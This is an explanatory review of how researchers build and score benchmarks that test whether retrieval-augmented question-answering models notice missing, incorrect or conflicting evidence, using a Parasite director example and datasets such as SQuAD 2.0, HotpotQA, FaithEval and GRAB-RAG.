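# Testing whether question-answering models recognise missing or incorrect evidence

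## What does it mean to recognise missing or incorrect evidence?

Open-domain question answering is the task of answering factual questions on any subject, usually using passages that a program retrieves from a large collection of text. Large language models now do the answering, as in the search modes of ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude. Sometimes the retrieved passages are on the right topic but lack the fact the question needs, and sometimes they are wrong. Researchers test how models cope by giving them passages with a known fault and examining their responses. Whether a model has recognised the fault depends on what the fault is and what counts as recognition, so a test score means little until both are defined.

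### Retrieving and reading

The standard design has two parts, a retriever that selects passages and a model that reads them. *Reading Wikipedia to Answer Open-Domain Questions* (2017) describes an early version, DrQA, which looked for answers only in Wikipedia. Its retriever compared the words and word pairs in the question with those in each article. Its reader, a neural network, marked the stretch of text most likely to be the answer, so it could only copy answers from the text. In *Retrieval-Augmented Generation for Knowledge-Intensive NLP Tasks* (2020), Lewis, Perez and colleagues replaced this reader with a generator, a language model that composes the answer itself. They split Wikipedia into 21 million chunks of a hundred words. One network turned each chunk into a vector (a list of numbers), and another did the same for the question. The generator received the chunks whose vectors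 best matched the question's, five or ten of them during training. Many details have changed since, but the model still receives the question together with a set of top-ranked passages, called the context.

A generator also learns many facts during training, which it can reproduce without reading any passage. These facts are called its parametric knowledge because they are stored in the model's parameters, or weights. *How Much Knowledge Can You Pack Into the Parameters* (2020) measures this knowledge by giving a model only the question, a task called closed-book question answering. Evaluators now use the same procedure as a no-context test, to find out what a model knows before it reads. Parametric knowledge can be useful. Lewis and colleagues found that their generator sometimes gave the right answer when none of the retrieved passages contained it, which a reader that only copies from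 the passages could never do. But it also makes reading harder to test, because a right answer no longer proves that the model took it from the passages.

A retriever's output contains no warning when the search has failed. *Relevance Is Not Sufficient Evidence* (Chen, Hua and Xiao, 2026) contrasts this with a web cache, which reports a miss when it does not hold the requested page. A semantic search returns its best-matching passages whether or not any of them contains the answer, so a later step has to judge whether they do.

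### One question, four contexts

Chen and colleagues give the example "When was *Parasite*'s director born?" Answering it requires combining two passages, which researchers call multi-hop reasoning. One passage names Bong Joon-ho as the film's director, and the other gives 1969 as the year of his birth. The table shows this full context and three ways to spoil it. The year 1972 in the table is made up.

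| Context | What the passages contain | Answers they support |
|---|---|---|
| Full | Bong Joon-ho directed *Parasite*; Bong's birth year is 1969 | 1969 |
| Missing evidence | Bong Joon-ho directed *Parasite*; the film won an award in 2019 | none |
| Incorrect evidence | Bong Joon-ho directed *Parasite*; Bong's birth year is 1972 | 1972 |
| Conflicting evidence | Bong Joon-ho directed *Parasite*; one passage has 1969 as the birth year, another has 1972 | 1969 and 1972, with nothing to decide between them |

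A tester could also create missing evidence by deleting the birth-year passage without replacing it. Replacing it with the award passage creates a harder case. The award passage is about the right film and contains a year, so the context looks complete at a glance. A passage that is close to the topic but doesn't contain the answer is called a hard negative.

Whether evidence is missing depends on the whole context, not on any one passage. *EviBench* (2026), a test with questions about products, distinguishes cases where the remaining sources still settle the question from cases where they do not. Suppose the context about *Parasite* also included a magazine profile which mentioned that the film's director turned fifty in 2019. The question could then be answered without the birth-year passage, and a model that declined to answer would be wrong.

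Similarly, passages can differ without conflicting. "1969" and "September 1969" are compatible, and passages about two different films called *Parasite* could give different birth years that are both right. *DRAGged into Conflicts* (Cattan, Jacovi and colleagues, 2025) sorts such cases by cause, because the cause determines the proper response. If the answers are compatible, the model should combine them. If opinions or research findings differ, it should report the debate neutrally. If a source is out of date, it should prefer the newer one, and if a source is simply wrong, it should set it aside. In the paper's example of a plain error, one source gives the release date of the fifth season of *Prison Break* as 4 April 2017, when it premiered, and another gives 30 May, when it ended.

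*EviBench* uses "conflict" only for incompatible evidence about the same fact that nothing available can resolve. It treats abstention as the right response, which means declining to answer and acknowledging that the answer is not available. This differs less from Cattan and colleagues' view than it seems to, because a reader has grounds for choosing 1969 when the evidence is an encyclopedia entry against an anonymous comment, but not when it is two bare sentences, as in the table.

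*From Evidence to Judgment* (2025) distinguishes conflict among documents from conflict between the documents and a model's parametric knowledge. In the table, "conflicting evidence" means only the first kind. The context with the single false year has no internal conflict, but it contradicts the parametric knowledge of any model that has learned when Bong was born.

### Sufficient context

*Sufficient Context* (Joren, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) gives the most useful definition. A context is sufficient for a question if and only if the question has a plausible answer given the information in the context. To be plausible, an answer only has to be of the right kind, such as a location for a question about a birthplace. The reader may combine facts from several passages but may not supply connections that the passages lack. In the paper's example, a passage that gives New York as the birthplace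 of Bob's mother isn't enough to infer where Bob was born. The context becomes sufficient if it also says that Bob's mother is Alice and that all Alice's children were born in New York.

This definition doesn't mention a correct answer, which distinguishes it from the older notion of attribution. *Measuring Attribution in Natural Language Generation Models* (Rashkin, Nikolaev and colleagues, 2021) starts with a finished statement *s* and a source *P*, and tests whether an ordinary listener would affirm "According to *P*, *s*". Joren and colleagues require only that some statement would pass this test, and they do not need to know which one. A context that supports the reference answer (the one the test designers hold to be true) is therefore sufficient, but a sufficient context may support a different answer.

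The context with the false year is an example. Its passages identify Bong as the director and give 1972 as his year of birth. "1972" is the right kind of answer, it follows from the passages, and a careful reader with no other information would give it. The context is therefore sufficient, although the answer is false. Joren and colleagues accept this deliberately, because they wanted a property that one can judge while a system is running, when no reference answer is available, and that errors in a dataset's reference answers would not affect.

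Taken literally, the definition would also count the conflicting context as sufficient, since 1969 is a plausible answer and the definition requires only that one exist. In the surrounding discussion, however, Joren and colleagues class contradictory and inconclusive contexts as insufficient, and they require a context with several plausible answers to include the means of telling them apart. *Bridging the Detection-to-Abstention Gap in Reasoning Models under Insufficient Information* (Gu, Li and colleagues, 2026) avoids the difficulty by writing *F*(*c*, *q*) for the set of answers that a context *c* supports for a question *q*, and calling the question answerable when that set has exactly one member. The set is {1969} for the full context, empty when the birth year is missing, and has two members when the years conflict, so counting members detects both faults. Counting does not detect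 the false year, because the set is then {1972}, which also has one member.

Chen and colleagues insist that sufficiency in this sense depends on the question and the passages, not on what the model already knows. If the birth-year passage is removed, a model that remembers 1969 can still answer correctly, but the context is insufficient. Joren and colleagues describe an ideal in which a model may combine the context with its parametric knowledge and abstains only when the two together are not enough. Chen and colleagues object to training on this basis because it rewards a model for learning where its own knowledge ends rather than for judging the passages. The choice seems to depend partly on purpose, since 1969 from any source is enough for someone who just wants the birth year, but not for someone who wants an answer that the cited documents support.

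### Absence and falsehood

In *Prompt-Based Abstention Fails Under Misleading Context*, Setiawan (2026) points out that detecting missing evidence requires judging whether the passages are sufficient, while detecting misleading evidence requires checking them against the facts. A reader who knew nothing about cinema could search the passages for a year of birth and report that there is none, but would find nothing wrong with the version containing the false year, because nothing in those two sentences shows whether 1972 or 1969 is correct. Setiawan gives the example of a passage about the singer Tami Lynn in which the name is changed to Anne Archer. The altered passage reads as smoothly as the original but supports a wrong answer to the question of who sang a particular song.

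Detecting the error takes information from outside the passage. This might come from a second passage, a fresh search or the model's parametric knowledge; Setiawan uses the answer a model gives without any passages as a point of comparison. If a second passage disagrees with the first, at least one of them is false, but the disagreement doesn't show which. Even obvious errors can require outside knowledge to detect. If the passage had put Bong's birth in 2015, a reader would object at once that a four-year-old does not direct a feature film, but only because the reader knows about children and when the film appeared.

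Each of these outside sources can fail. A model's memory may be outdated or mistaken, and it may contain nothing about an obscure person. In that case, "1972" is a faithful reading of the only evidence available, even though the answer is wrong. Whether a test should count this as a failure of judgement is debatable, because the model could have done better only by treating every passage it could not confirm as unreliable, and a system that did that would gain little from retrieval.

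### Noticing, acting and self-knowledge

Suppose a model receives the context without the birth year and replies that Bong was born in 1970. It may have failed to detect that the year was missing, or it may have detected this and answered anyway, a pattern that Gu and colleagues call the detection-to-abstention gap. Many current models write out intermediate reasoning before they answer. A model may write there that information is missing, but then make an assumption and give a definite answer. Gu and colleagues therefore use another language model to search the reasoning for signs of detection, and they check separately whether the final response abstains. Counting only abstentions would not distinguish the two failures, which presumably need different fixes.

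A model notices a fault if the fault registers somewhere in its output, and acts on it if the final response changes accordingly. It can act without abstaining. If the passage gives the false year, a model that has memorised the true one can reject the passage and answer 1969. Abstention also doesn't prove that the model noticed the fault, because a model that declines half of all questions will decline many with faulty contexts whether or not it noticed anything wrong.

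Self-knowledge of errors is the ability to tell which of one's own answers are, or would be, wrong. Flagging missing evidence does not by itself show this ability, because a model can be right without sufficient evidence and wrong with it. If the passages omit Bong's birth year, a model that remembers 1969 can correctly report the omission, even though the answer it withheld would have been right. A model given the full context may still misread it, and self-knowledge would then mean doubting the answer even though the evidence is sound. A model with no memory of Bong that reads "1972" has good grounds for its answer but is wrong, and even an accurate judgement of sufficiency would not reveal the error.

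### Readers of cited answers

These distinctions matter to people who rely on answers with citations, because a cited source can support a false claim. Rashkin and colleagues deliberately leave the quality of the source to other measures. *Measuring Google AI Overviews* (2026), an audit of the AI-written summaries in Google's search results, has separate labels for claims that no cited page addresses, claims that a cited page contradicts, and claims on which two cited pages conflict. It labels a claim "clear" if a cited page literally supports it, so the claim that Bong was born in 1972 would be clear if it cited the false passage.

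Few readers check the sources that chatbots cite. In *Citations and Trust in LLM Generated Answers*, Ding, Facciani and colleagues (2025) had 303 paid participants ask a chatbot their own questions and rate their trust in each reply, which had zero, one or five citations. Some participants saw relevant citations, while others saw links from other people's questions. Participants trusted replies with citations more, even when the links were random, but inspected a citation for only 193 of the 1,976 replies that had any. Ouyang and Narechania (2026) found much the same with twelve students and nine assistants in *Analyzing the Presentation, Content, and Utilization of References in LLM-powered Conversational AI*. Hover and click rates for references were below 25 per cent on every assistant, yet satisfaction was high.

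Neither group had much at stake in the answers, and a patient reading about a drug might well check more often. Checking would reveal a link unrelated to the claim but not the false birth year, because the linked page also gives 1972.

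## How are contexts with missing or incorrect evidence made?

Anyone can write the faulty contexts for *Parasite* by hand in a few minutes, but a benchmark (a fixed set of test items on which researchers compare models) needs hundreds or thousands of them, and its builder has to be reasonably sure that each contains only the intended fault. Most methods for making them come from datasets built between 2018 and 2021 for much weaker models. Current benchmarks still use these methods, so the methods' defects still matter, though the older models' scores matter little now.

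### Writing questions that a passage does not answer

One way to create missing evidence is to leave the passage alone and write a question that it does not answer. Rajpurkar, Jia and Liang (2018) did this on a large scale in *Know What You Don't Know*. They started from the Stanford Question Answering Dataset (SQuAD), in which every question had an answer in the accompanying Wikipedia paragraph. A model could do well on SQuAD by picking the phrase that seemed most related to the question, without checking whether the paragraph supported it. So they paid crowdworkers, people who do small tasks online, to write up to five unanswerable questions for each paragraph. The resulting dataset, SQuAD 2.0, combines 53,775 of these with answerable questions from the original.

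Each question the workers wrote had to mention things in the paragraph, and the paragraph had to contain a plausible wrong answer, meaning something of the right type. One paragraph, about American wildlife law, mentions a 1937 treaty against hunting certain whales and the Bald Eagle Protection Act of 1940. A worker asked for the name of the 1937 treaty. The paragraph doesn't give it, but a careless reader might answer with the Bald Eagle Protection Act. Without these rules, a program could spot many unanswerable questions by noticing that they share few words with the paragraph, or that a question is about a company when the paragraph names none. About half of the wrong answers that people and programs gave to the unanswerable questions exactly matched the plausible ones.

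Workers often made a question unanswerable with one small change. In a sample of 100, they had swapped a name, number or date in 21 and used an antonym in 20. For example, one paragraph said that the extinction of the dinosaurs allowed the rainforest to spread, and the question asked which extinction led to its decline. Rajpurkar and colleagues compared these questions with two kinds that took less human effort. One kind paired an existing question with a different paragraph from the same article, and the other used fixed rules to swap names, numbers and antonyms. The answerable questions were the same each time. The hand-written questions were the hardest for the best reading system, which scored 67.6 out of 100 with them, 83.0 with the mismatched paragraphs and 89.6 with the rule-made questions.

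The weakness of SQuAD 2.0's unanswerable questions is that the workers who wrote them had read the paragraph and were trying to trick someone. *Challenges in Information-Seeking QA* (Asai and Choi, 2020) cites an earlier analysis that found these questions mostly imitate a confused questioner, with invented names and contradicted facts. A model given the paragraph could already separate answerable from unanswerable questions with 94 per cent accuracy. People who use a search engine have not seen the page it will return, and their questions are unanswerable for other reasons.

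### Real questions on the wrong page

Natural Questions contains anonymised queries that people typed into Google. TyDi QA contains questions that native speakers of eleven languages wrote without knowing the answers. In both datasets, an annotator receives a Wikipedia page after the question is written and looks for a paragraph that answers it. If the page has no answer, or the answer needs information from more than one paragraph, the annotator marks the question unanswerable. This happens with half of the questions in Natural Questions and three fifths of those in TyDi QA.

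To find out why, Asai and Choi took 450 such cases from Natural Questions and 350 from the Bengali, Japanese, Korean, Russian and Telugu parts of TyDi QA, using only questions that every annotator had called unanswerable. They and five native speakers then searched the web for answers and sorted the cases by cause. For TyDi QA, the table gives the lowest and highest share among the five languages.

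| Cause | Example from Natural Questions | Natural Questions (%) | TyDi QA (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| The page lacks a simple fact | When season 2 of *This Is Us* came out on DVD | 25 | 50–74 |
| The answer needs a longer explanation | How a Bernese mountain dog differs from a Swiss mountain dog | 20 | 0–11 |
| The answer combines several paragraphs or pages | How many Indian states have an international border | 6 | 0–32 |
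| The question is vague or malformed | "the judds love can build a bridge album" | 38 | 2–14 |
| The question has a false premise | Which *Harry Potter* film came out in 2008 (none did) | 3 | 0–6 |
| The annotator missed the answer | Who played Will Smith's girlfriend in *Independence Day* | 8 | 1–18 |

Only the first row is a clear case of missing evidence, and it accounts for a quarter of the total in Natural Questions. A better context would not help with a malformed question, and the sensible response is to ask what the user meant. In the last row, the page does contain the answer, so a test that relied on the label would penalise a model for answering correctly. The second and third rows are partly a result of the rule that a single paragraph must contain the whole answer. A current model that combines information from several paragraphs might answer some of these questions from the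 same page. A test that uses every "unanswerable" item from Natural Questions therefore measures several abilities at once.

TyDi QA is cleaner in this respect, because its gaps usually come from a search that returned the wrong page. Some are easy to notice. A Japanese question asking how old the American football coach Vince Lombardi was when he died came with a page about a voice actor who had played a character named Vincent. Others more closely resemble hard negatives. A question about who sang "Angel of My Life" came with a page about Billy Joel's song "My Life", and a model confidently answered "Billy Joel".

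Asai and Choi found that other websites contained most of the simple facts missing from the Natural Questions pages. A current model may well have been trained on those sites, so a correct answer to one of these questions is not necessarily a lucky guess. The dataset also does not pair these questions with pages that answer them, so it cannot show how the model behaves on the same questions when nothing is missing.

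### Deleting a passage

To make a context with missing evidence, the builder starts with a question and a set of passages that together answer it, then removes a passage that the answer depends on. Researchers call this a paired design because the model receives the same question with both the complete and incomplete contexts. HotpotQA, a dataset of about 113,000 multi-hop questions, suits this method because each question comes with ten paragraphs and annotations identify the two that support the answer, so a program can do the deleting.

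*Is Multihop QA in DIRE Condition?* (Trivedi, Balasubramanian and colleagues, 2020) turned deletion into a stricter test to address what it calls disconnected reasoning. Its example is a question about which country became independent in the year the Cold War began. One paragraph dates the start of the Cold War to 1947, and another dates India's independence to the same year. If no other paragraph mentions a country gaining independence, a model can correctly answer "India" without using the Cold War paragraph, and it would have given the same answer if that paragraph had been missing.

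Their remedy is to compare contexts with and without all the supporting facts, a test they call contrastive support sufficiency. Suppose that the context *C* contains two supporting paragraphs, *f*₁ and *f*₂, and that *r* is a randomly chosen paragraph that supports nothing. The model sees three versions of the context and has to label each one:

- *C* without *f*₁, which is insufficient;
- *C* without *f*₂, which is insufficient;
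- *C* without *r*, which is sufficient.

Removing *r* from the third version leaves nine paragraphs in every version, so the model can't tell them apart by counting paragraphs. If the model gets any of the three labels wrong, it scores zero for the whole question. Otherwise, its score is the score of its answer to the sufficient version. A model that gives every context the same label therefore scores zero.

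Trivedi and colleagues tested how well a model could still score by cheating. They trained XLNet, a language model from 2019, on contexts that always lacked at least one supporting paragraph, so it never had all the facts it would need to connect. It scored 59.8 out of 100 on the original answering task and 40.7 on the new grouped task, which suggests that the grouped task is harder to cheat on but that a model can still earn many points that way.

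Deleting evidence without the balancing step makes the faulty context shorter. Chen and colleagues do this with the *Parasite* question and note that the number of passages falls from two to one. The drop could act as a cue, a surface feature that lets a model predict the correct response without judging the evidence. Deletion can also leave a noticeable gap in continuous prose, where one paragraph refers back to another. For such texts, Trivedi and colleagues suggest replacing facts instead.

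The choice of which passage to delete also matters. If the builder deletes the birth-year passage, the *Parasite* context contains no birth year. If the passage naming the director is deleted instead, the context still says that Bong Joon-ho was born in 1969, and a model that remembers who made the film will answer correctly. The context is insufficient in both cases, but answering "1969" in the second is a very different failure from inventing a year in the first. A benchmark that pools the two cases scores them the same.

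### Replacing passages and questions

Filling the gap with a hard negative keeps the number of passages constant. In GRAB-RAG, Setiawan's benchmark for small models, the version with missing evidence consists of five hard negatives. Setiawan excludes the passages known to support the answer and any others that contain a form of the answer, then takes the five that a retriever ranks highest for the question. These are the kind of near miss that a real search produces. The pool from which negatives are drawn matters, because Rajpurkar and colleagues found that mismatched paragraphs from a single article were often not very relevant to the question, which made them easy to identify.

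The filter is the weak point because it compares strings of characters. The magazine profile that gives the age of *Parasite*'s director in 2019 would pass because it doesn't contain "1969". The builder would then label the evidence missing, and the benchmark would mark a model wrong for working out the right answer from his age.

A builder can also keep the passages and change the question. For example, the full *Parasite* context becomes insufficient if the user asks when the film's composer was born. *Recognition-Refusal Misalignment in LLMs* (2026) uses this method with 800 pairs of questions from SQuAD 2.0. Each pair has one answerable and one unanswerable question about the same paragraph, so the topic and style of the passage cannot explain a difference in the model's responses. However, the wording of the questions can still explain a difference. In Asai and Choi's comparison, a classifier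 that saw only the questions in SQuAD 2.0 was right 63 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent for guessing.

The 2026 pairs use only the first 150 words of a long paragraph, and this shortening could remove the answer to the "answerable" question. The builders therefore kept an answerable question only if its answer was still at the exact position given in the original annotation. Searching the shortened text for the answer would not have been enough, because the same word or year may appear there for another reason.

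These methods all remove a fact from the context, but not from the model's memory. One solution is to use facts that are newer than both the collection of passages and the model's training. *DeclineCraft* (Thakur, Saparov and Ribeiro, 2026) does this with additions to the video game *Minecraft*, such as a type of horse armour that an older copy of the game's wiki doesn't mention. The questions stop working once a new model trains on the later pages, so the builder has to keep replacing them. A question's wording can also reveal that it is about a later addition, so *DeclineCraft* leaves out any question that contains a word like "new" or "recently".

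### Substituting the answer

For incorrect evidence, the builder needs a passage that supports a definite but false answer. The usual method is entity substitution, which Longpre, Perisetla and colleagues (2021), in *Entity-Based Knowledge Conflicts in Question Answering*, worked out for large datasets. With a later check for other names of the answer, it has four steps:

1. Find the answer in the passage. A program that recognises names tags the reference answer as a person, date, number, organisation or location. Questions with any other kind of answer drop out.
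2. Choose a replacement of the same type, for instance the answer to another question in the dataset.
3. Replace every mention of the original answer in the passage.
4. Search the edited passage for other forms of the true answer, and remove them or discard the passage.

One of their questions is about whom the United States fought in the First World War. The original passage reports that the country declared war on Germany on 6 April 1917. The edited passage is the same except that Taiwan replaces Germany.

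Longpre and colleagues made these passages to test whether a model reads the passage or recites what it learned in training, so they counted the passage's answer, "Taiwan", as right and the remembered answer, "Germany", as a failure. Setiawan builds passages in almost the same way but counts answers like "Taiwan" as failures, so how a passage is made doesn't by itself determine what a good response is.

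The table shows how different replacement policies change a sentence in which Saint Peter guards the gates of heaven. Longpre and colleagues graded 80 to 100 examples of each policy. "Fluent" is the share in which the replacement fitted grammatically, and "correct" is the share in which a human reader of the edited passage picked out the intended answer.

| Replacement | Saint Peter becomes | Fluent (%) | Correct (%) |
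|---|---|---|---|
| None (original passage) | Saint Peter | 98 | 91 |
| Another name for the same person | Simon Peter | 86 | 80 |
| Same type, from the same dataset | Mary Quant | 84 | 82 |
| Same type, chosen by popularity | John Wayne | 98 | 87 |
| Different type | the United Nations | 16 | not measured |

The second row is a control. "Simon Peter" is still true, so if a model changes its answer, the edit alone caused the change. The last row is deliberate nonsense and tests whether a model notices an impossible answer. An edit like the third or fourth row is better for imitating a real error.

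The fourth step of the procedure takes the most work, because passages refer to the same thing in many ways. Setiawan deletes shortened forms of the answer as well as the full form, and skips passages in which certain variants, such as a possessive, would remain. If the answer is a year, the program moves it by ten, twenty or thirty years. It changes other numbers by 10 to 30 per cent, and replaces names with others that a name recogniser found in the dataset's passages. After all the filters, Setiawan could make a misleading passage for 202 of 500 questions from Natural Questions and 330 of 500 from HotpotQA. Results from such a benchmark therefore apply to questions with short, easily swapped answers, and a model might behave differently with a false explanation of how something works.

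Setiawan inspected 200 of the edited passages and rated 59 per cent fluent, 28 per cent borderline and 13 per cent broken. In a passage about the American football coach with the most wins, the program had replaced "Don Shula" with "Linda Warren", but the next sentence still began with "Shula retired". Another passage had a programme airing on "the Pakistan Navy (NBC)". A broken passage described a conflict between the Republic of Indonesia and a brewery. Passages with swapped organisation names had the worst results, with 41 per cent broken, because the "organisation" label covers companies, sports teams and political bodies.

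A passage can be fluent but implausible. Setiawan gave a fluent rating to a sentence saying that Jaime Jarrín, a baseball broadcaster, took office as President of India in 2017. A model that has learned anything about Jarrín or Indian politics would have good reason to reject it. Replacing one plausible politician with another would make a harder test, but the fluency rating doesn't distinguish between the two kinds of swap.

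### Generating an argument for a false answer

Substitution changes one name and leaves the surrounding text as it was. Xie, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Adaptive Chameleon or Stubborn Sloth*, give an example in which London replaces Washington, D.C. as the capital of the USA, but the same sentence still mentions the Washington Monument, which points to the original answer. They suspected that models were rejecting such passages for being incoherent, and would be more likely to accept coherent falsehoods.

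One method uses a language model to write the false passage from scratch. Researchers first give the model under test a question without any passages, then record its answer and the supporting background facts it generates. For a question about the chief scientist of Google DeepMind, the answer might be Demis Hassabis, supported by a description of how he founded the company. The researchers then choose a different answer of the same type, such as Jeff Dean, and instruct ChatGPT to make up evidence for it.

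A second program, trained to judge whether one text implies another, must then confirm that each passage supports its answer. Xie and colleagues checked 200 of its judgements by hand and found 99 per cent correct. They also show the model its own background facts and repeat the question. If the model changes its answer, they drop the question, because the original answer was not firm enough to set up a conflict with other evidence. This second check removed 4.7 per cent of ChatGPT's answers on one dataset and 16.6 per cent of those from Vicuna-33B, a smaller model.

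Models mostly kept their own answers when the false passage was made by substitution, but readily accepted a generated one. The earlier impression that language models ignore contrary evidence seems to have come largely from how researchers built the evidence. For this reason alone, results from substituted and generated passages should not be averaged together.

A passage generated to contradict a model's answer may be correct, because the model's answer may be wrong. One model answered that Martin Ransohoff had produced the film *The Cardinal*, and the generated counter-evidence correctly credited Otto Preminger. To test incorrect evidence this way, a builder has to keep only the questions that the model first answered correctly.

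The other defect is that ChatGPT wrote the passages to persuade. In one that claims Néma is the capital of the Kingdom of France, it invented a government website listing Néma as the capital and added a royal palace. Real mistakes are usually less elaborate. A page with the wrong birth year for Bong Joon-ho, for example, would just give the year. A model may therefore accept a generated passage because of the invented authority, or reject it because of the style. *FutureBench* (Lai and Huang, 2026) reduces the second risk by having the same model write a true, a false and an insufficient passage for each question, all in the style of a news report and of similar length.

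### Collecting faulty evidence from the web

Researchers can also collect existing incorrect evidence instead of creating it. In *A Reality Check on Context Utilisation for Retrieval-Augmented Generation*, Hagström, Marjanović and colleagues (2024) built DRUID, a dataset of 5,490 claim-passage pairs, from 1,329 claims that professional fact-checkers had assessed. They paired each claim with the fact-checker's own summary and up to four paragraphs that ranked highest in Google and Bing searches. Two paid annotators judged whether each passage was relevant and where it stood on a scale from "supports" to "refutes", with four grades of insufficient evidence in between. A passage counts as incorrect evidence if it supports a claim that the fact-checkers found false.

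About half of the passages in DRUID took no clear position or did not contain enough information to settle the claim. Contradictions between passages and a model's memory were less common than in artificial datasets. The answers that Llama 3.1 8B, a small open model, gave from memory contradicted 58 per cent of the supporting passages in DRUID. This compares with 97 per cent of the supporting passages in CounterFact, which researchers generated from templates, and 71 per cent of the refuting passages in ConflictQA, a dataset by Xie and colleagues. The real passages were also longer and more hedged than the artificial ones. A benchmark made only of confident contradictions therefore tests a situation that is less common in deployed systems than insufficient evidence.

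Natural evidence offers less control. DRUID does not pair passages that differ only in the crucial fact, so when a model goes wrong, the cause might be the passage's length, source, hedging or some mixture of these. Hagström and colleagues looked for a single property that predicted how models used the passages, but found only weak correlations. Some passages also appeared after the claim had become public and may contain the verdict. The task also differs somewhat from answering an open question, because the model has to judge whether a claim is true or false.

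In *Open Domain Question Answering with Conflicting Contexts*, Liu, Ning and colleagues (2024) took 1,510 questions that earlier annotators had marked as unambiguous and retrieved up to ten Google results for each. Trained crowdworkers found different answers among the results for 25 per cent of the questions. For example, the results for the release date of Kendrick Lamar's first album included 2011, 2003 and the end of the 2010s. The dataset, QACC, is good evidence that contexts can conflict without anyone altering them.

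The 25 per cent figure depends on a loose definition of conflict. Liu and colleagues count a conflict whenever two results, read separately, lead to different answers, which they acknowledge is weaker than contradiction. Questions that begin with "how" produced conflicts almost 40 per cent of the time, probably because they allow different but compatible answers. Cattan and colleagues would want a model to combine many of these answers rather than report a dispute. The workers also had to pick the correct answer, and the reason they gave most often was that most of the results agreed on it. This is a sensible method, but it fails when many pages copy the same mistake.

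### Checking the result

Whichever method they use, builders first have to search each passage for the true answer. Lai and Huang's program accepts a false passage only if it contains the planted answer and not the true one, and accepts an insufficient passage only if it contains neither. Setiawan ran a similar search on all 532 misleading passages and found no exact match for the true answer. But the search missed "Shula" and "(NBC)", and it would miss any paraphrase. A passage can also contain the words of an answer without supporting it. A person, or a program like the one Xie and colleagues used, therefore has to check the meaning as well.

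Other passages in the context may still support the original answer after one passage is edited. Suppose a builder changes Bong's birth year to 1972 in one passage but overlooks a magazine profile that gives his age as fifty in 2019. The model then has conflicting rather than incorrect evidence, and it would be right to point out the disagreement. In GRAB-RAG, the other four passages are hard negatives screened with a string search to exclude the answer. Thakur and colleagues use a more thorough check for missing evidence, in which a separate language model reads ten retrieved passages and looks for both the missing fact and anything else that would answer the question. They also ask the models the questions without any passages, in case the models learned the answers in training.

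Fluency needs checking because an awkward edit can be a cue to the model that something is wrong. The effect may be small. When Setiawan recalculated the results without the broken passages, the rate at which models answered from misleading contexts rose only from 33.0 to 34.1 per cent. This is the expected direction, though, and the difference would presumably be larger in a benchmark whose builder was less strict about replacements.

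None of these checks replaces reading a sample by hand. Thakur and colleagues read all their unanswerable questions and threw out 21 that were malformed, including some about items that don't exist in the game. But people make mistakes too. One person rated Setiawan's 200 passages, and a single worker labelled each question in QACC. When one of Liu's team relabelled 50 of those questions, agreement on whether a conflict existed was 0.615, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the level expected by chance.

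Rajpurkar and colleagues inspected 100 "unanswerable" questions in SQuAD 2.0 and found that 7 had an answer in the paragraph. If that rate holds throughout the dataset, a perfect reader would score about 93 per cent on the questions labelled unanswerable, and a model that scored 97 per cent would have to be declining some answerable questions.

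## How are the responses scored?

A model that receives the *Parasite* context with the false birth year might reply "1972", reply "1969" from memory, or abstain. Each of these responses counts as correct in at least one current benchmark and as incorrect in another.

### Four rules for the right response

*FaithEval* (Ming, Purushwalkam and colleagues, 2025) rewards a model for following its passages even when they are false. The table compares this rule with those used in FutureBench (Lai and Huang), GRAB-RAG (Setiawan) and DeclineCraft (Thakur and colleagues). The last column covers the case where the context omits the birth year but the model remembers 1969.

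| Benchmark | False year, reply "1972" | False year, reply "1969" | False year, abstention | Missing year, reply "1969" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FaithEval | right | wrong | wrong | wrong |
| FutureBench | wrong | right | counted separately | right |
| GRAB-RAG | wrong | wrong | right | wrong |
| DeclineCraft | not tested | not tested | not tested | right |

FaithEval's false passages contradict well-known facts. One question asks why a tree branch floats on water, and the accompanying text, written by a language model, describes wood as magnetic. The correct response is "Wood is magnetic". The prompt includes an instruction to use only the information in the context, so the task measures whether a model can answer from the text when it conflicts with what the model learned in training. Ming and colleagues argue that this matters in healthcare, finance and law. Someone who asks about a contract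 or a patient's notes wants to know what the document contains, and general knowledge is an unreliable source for that.

The wording of a question can make this the only sensible rule. In an example from *HalluLens* (Bang, Ji and colleagues, 2025), a document places the 2024 Summer Olympics on Mars, and the user asks where they took place "according to the doc". "Paris" is true but is the wrong answer to that question. Bang and colleagues think developers must decide for each application whether following the input matters more than being factually right. *Thomson* (2026), which relates its tests to legal practice, uses FaithEval's questions with missing and conflicting evidence but not those with counterfactual passages.

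Lai and Huang keep the true answer as the target under every prompt, so they measure whether the user gets the truth. When the passage is false, a model can succeed only if it can answer correctly without it, so they first test models with no context. They also measure accuracy with true passages, because a model could avoid every planted answer by ignoring the passages. One prompt forbids outside knowledge, and a model that gives the planted answer under it is following instructions, so they use that result only as a reference point.

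Setiawan accepts only abstention when the context is misleading, on the grounds that the benchmark tests whether a model detects unreliable evidence. A model that replies "1969" may have detected the false year or ignored the passages, and either way the user gets no warning about the source. However, Setiawan's prompts also tell the model to use only the context, and most add that it should abstain if the context does not contain enough information. The context with the false year does contain enough information, so a model that follows these instructions literally will reply "1972" and fail. The score therefore partly reflects a mismatch between the instructions and the scoring rule.

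The rule that Thakur and colleagues use is close to the ideal that Joren and colleagues described, in which a model may draw on its memory as well as the passages. It measures whether the system as a whole recognises when it lacks the information to answer. Thakur and colleagues also tried a prompt that allowed models to use only the passage provided. Models then declined 93 to 99 per cent of the unanswerable questions, but also 33 to 78 per cent of the answerable ones, compared with 5 to 19 per cent under the usual prompt. Many of these refusals of answerable questions followed the instruction, because the single passage provided was the one the question was based on in only 46 per cent of the answerable cases.

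### What the rates count

Once an evaluator has chosen a rule, the main measures are simple fractions.

| Measure | Formula |
|---|---|
| Answer rate when the model should abstain | answers ÷ questions that call for abstention |
| False abstention rate | abstentions ÷ questions that the evidence answers |
| False-answer adoption | planted answers ÷ questions with a false passage |
| Coverage | answers ÷ all questions |
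| Accuracy among answered questions | right answers ÷ answers |

With misleading evidence, the answer rate is at least as high as the rate of false-answer adoption, because it also includes other wrong answers and right answers from memory. A low answer rate may just mean that a model answers few questions of any kind. Phi-4-mini, one of the three small models in GRAB-RAG, seemed more careful than the others with misleading evidence, but it also answered fewer questions with good evidence. When Setiawan divided the answer rate with misleading evidence by the rate with good evidence, all three models failed on roughly half of the questions.

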